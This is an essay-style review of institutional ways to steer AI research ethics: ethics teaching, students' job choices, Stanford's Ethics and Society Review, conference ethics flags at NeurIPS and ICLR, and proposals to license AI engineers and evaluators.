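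A later study didn't find the decline. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, surveyed students at four other American universities between 2015 and 2019. On a version of Cech's scale of social aims, the average score barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95. Students also did slightly better on a short test of ethical knowledge and judgement, and became more likely to reject the view that an engineer's first duty is to her employer. But only 226 of the 757 students who took the first survey completed all three, and all were volunteers. Neither study assigned students to different courses, so neither measures how much good an ethics course does.

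A course that improves students' moral reasoning may not improve their behaviour. Howland and colleagues describe earlier research in which 450 engineering students reasoned better about moral problems after two years and did more voluntary work, but were more likely to cheat. A university that judges its course by an exam could easily miss the cheating.

### What students do when they look for work

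The search for a first job is a better test because students who act on their values have to give something up. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from universities that taught AI ethics in some form. On average, respondents ranked ethical concerns last of six considerations, behind pay, professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture, in that order. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

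If a respondent objected to, say, military use of her work but had applied to a company with military contracts, the survey then showed her examples of what the company did, and she had to explain her choice. Only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply. One would take "an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Others said that the salary and reputation were worth it, that every large company does something objectionable, or that the company would just hire someone else.

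These results don't show that ethics teaching failed, because the survey had no comparison group of students without it. It also relied on a small group of volunteers. A ranking of priorities doesn't show what people would refuse to do, so someone who puts pay first might still turn down a job designing weapons. A student who fears homelessness may know what her course taught her but need another job offer more than further ethics teaching. A university could help by supporting students who look for work in government or at nonprofits.

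Respondents also underestimated how much their peers cared. They guessed that only 17% of people in their field were concerned or strongly concerned about military use of their work, but 30% of respondents were. They guessed that 1% were strongly concerned about invasions of privacy, but 22% were. A university or employer could correct this cheaply by publishing the results of an anonymous poll.

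### Concerned people without the power to act

Many people who bring ethical concerns to work find they can do little about them. Abdalla and colleagues describe 2023 research by David Widder and others on software engineers' ethical concerns. The engineers mostly worried about how others would use what they built, but had much less influence over its use than over its design. Alex Turner was in the same position at Google DeepMind, where he could write a framework for military contracts but couldn't make Google adopt it.

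Ethical concerns can get lost even where everyone shares a good cause, not only under commercial pressure. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who develop or govern AI systems against human trafficking, including police, researchers, companies and groups that support survivors. The interviewees often had genuine ethical commitments. Some of their concerns led to changes, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped, depending partly on what each profession and organisation saw as its responsibility.

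Some ethical problems look purely technical at first. Developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A team may treat this as a data quality problem and ask only how it affects accuracy, not whom the police will wrongly investigate. If the ethics specialist sees only the finished system, nobody may ask her about the choice of features. Fourteen interviews can show how such a concern gets lost, but they can't establish how often this happens.

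An institution should therefore find out who can act on a concern before it pays for more training. If an engineer can notice a problem but can't delay a release, change a contract or reach anyone who can, a better course will mostly help her describe problems she still can't fix.

### Review before the money arrives

Reviewers' concerns can have some influence on research because researchers need something from the reviewers. American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in experiments. Under federal guidance, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. Many boards therefore decline to review AI projects that don't experiment on people, even if the resulting system could harm many people.

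Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works for a large AI grant programme. Applicants submit a short statement describing their project's risks to society, the principles they will follow to reduce them, and how the research design applies those principles. The programme first chooses, on merit, which proposals it wants to fund. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads the statements, identifies further risks and suggests changes. Applicants receive the money only when the process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the grant programme makes the final decision.

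In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All the large ones and 29% of the small ones went through at least one further round of discussion. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all the researchers surveyed were willing to go through it again. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). The risks it saw most often were bias, deliberate misuse and worsening existing inequalities.

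In one project, researchers wanted to build a tool to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While writing their ethics statement, they realized that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They promised to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The review panel thought this was too little for a tool that would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for more help. Their request led the panel to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Most ethics statements achieve less, although this account comes from people who run or work with the review.

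The main strength of Stanford's process is its timing, since a plan is much easier to change than a finished system. The evidence for its effects is weaker. Although outsiders conducted the interviews, researchers were rating their own projects and may have wanted to please a programme that could fund them again, and there was no comparison group. The ratings also don't measure whether the researchers kept their promises. A funder could check by comparing each promise with the project a year later. If it had too few reviewers for every proposal, it could choose at random which low-risk ones to review, then ask someone who didn't know which had been reviewed to compare the results.

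Merely adding a question to the application form is likely to do less. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' questions about impact tend to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Companies don't depend on grants, but they could require a similar review before giving researchers something else they need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest permission to hire. At a frontier AI company, access to computing power would probably be more effective, because no large training run can start without it.

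### Review before publication

Conferences review research much later, usually after the authors have collected the data and run the experiments. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Authors now complete a checklist instead, stating whether they have followed the conference's code of ethics, discussed possible harms, and put safeguards on any data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer "no" if they explain why. Reviewers can also flag a paper for separate ethics review. In 2021 these reviews led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection.

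Conference rules on impact statements have changed what authors write, but not always by much. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) summarizes studies that found authors opting out of the statements, writing very little, or stressing benefits over risks. Researchers doing theoretical work also struggled to foresee its consequences. The paper's own analysis covers more than 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, in which the share of text about ethics or society fluctuated without a clear trend. Most of those papers were not subject to such rules, so this is only weak evidence about the rules' effect.

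Even a thoughtful ethics statement changes only the paper it appears in. Suppose a team has trained a face-recognition system on photographs of people who never agreed to it. Admitting this makes the paper more honest, but those people are better off only if the team asks for their consent, deletes the photographs or restricts access to the system.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, checked which kind of change authors make. They used ICLR, another major AI conference, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Of the 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The team found later public versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original.

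| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The procedures or methods, such as consent, data access or safety tests | 76 | 17% |

The authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version of the paper. In most of the 25 cases the team read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so the next conference's reviewers could easily miss it.

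The 17% includes changes the authors might have made anyway. But the study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it left out accepted papers, whose authors had more reason to satisfy the reviewers. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case changing nothing was right. The 17% can't be compared with Stanford's 58%, because it comes from outsiders comparing papers, while Stanford's figure comes from researchers rating their own projects.

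Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that an independent reviewer can check whether the problem remains. They also propose an ethics review before authors submit the full paper. Disclosure is easier and would require little of conferences, though it depends on authors' honesty. An early review would do more to change projects, but when they start collecting data, many teams don't know which conference they will submit to.

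### Licensing people who build AI

A licence could give AI developers some of the power to refuse that a bridge engineer gets from her seal. To become licensed in the United States, professional engineers usually have to earn an accredited degree, gain about four years of experience and pass two exams. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same licensing standards. Its statement calls for qualifications, experience and accountability but doesn't set out what an AI exam would contain.

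Examiners could already write a useful licensing exam for narrow AI. They could ask candidates to work out how many test photographs a crack detector needs, notice that the photographs don't resemble the ones it will process in use, and design a safe response for when it fails. For a general-purpose model, they could test knowledge of security, test design and honest reporting. But they couldn't test the ability to certify that the model is safe, because nobody knows how to do that, and a licence that implied its holder did would mislead the public.

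In 1999 ACM opposed licensing software engineers, partly because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature to assure the public that licensed engineers' software was safe. American examiners nevertheless introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but engineers could do the same job without passing it. The examiners dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

It is also unclear whom NSPE's proposal would cover. Someone who writes the software for a car's brakes clearly has a direct impact on public safety, but the developer of a general-purpose model could argue that the direct impact comes from the hospital that uses it. NSPE is right to include people who oversee the work, since managers often make the important decisions. But many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, and most American engineers never need a licence. Unless legislators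 removed this exemption for AI, the companies that train the largest models could mostly ignore the new rule.

The effect of licensing on conventional engineering is hard to measure. Wyoming passed the first state licensing law in 1907, and structures have become much safer since then, but design standards, materials, testing and inspection also improved. Every state now licenses engineers, so there is no unlicensed state to compare them with. The Hyatt Regency collapse happened even though the project had licensed engineers. The threat of losing a licence may have prevented an unknown number of other collapses.

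Licensing also has drawbacks. Qualifying takes years, which would keep out some capable people, and an exam on AI could be out of date before the first candidates passed it. Established practitioners may use the entry requirements to limit competition. These drawbacks are easier to justify if licensing applies only to the few people whose approval the law requires, rather than to everyone who writes code at an AI company.

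A state could therefore begin by licensing the people who approve narrow AI systems for use in settings such as bridges, vehicles and hospitals. For general-purpose models, it could license evaluators to attest only to which tests they ran and what they found, not to certify that the model is safe. If the law barred companies from publishing a safety report without a licensed evaluator's signature, an evaluator could refuse to sign a report that left out a test the model had failed.
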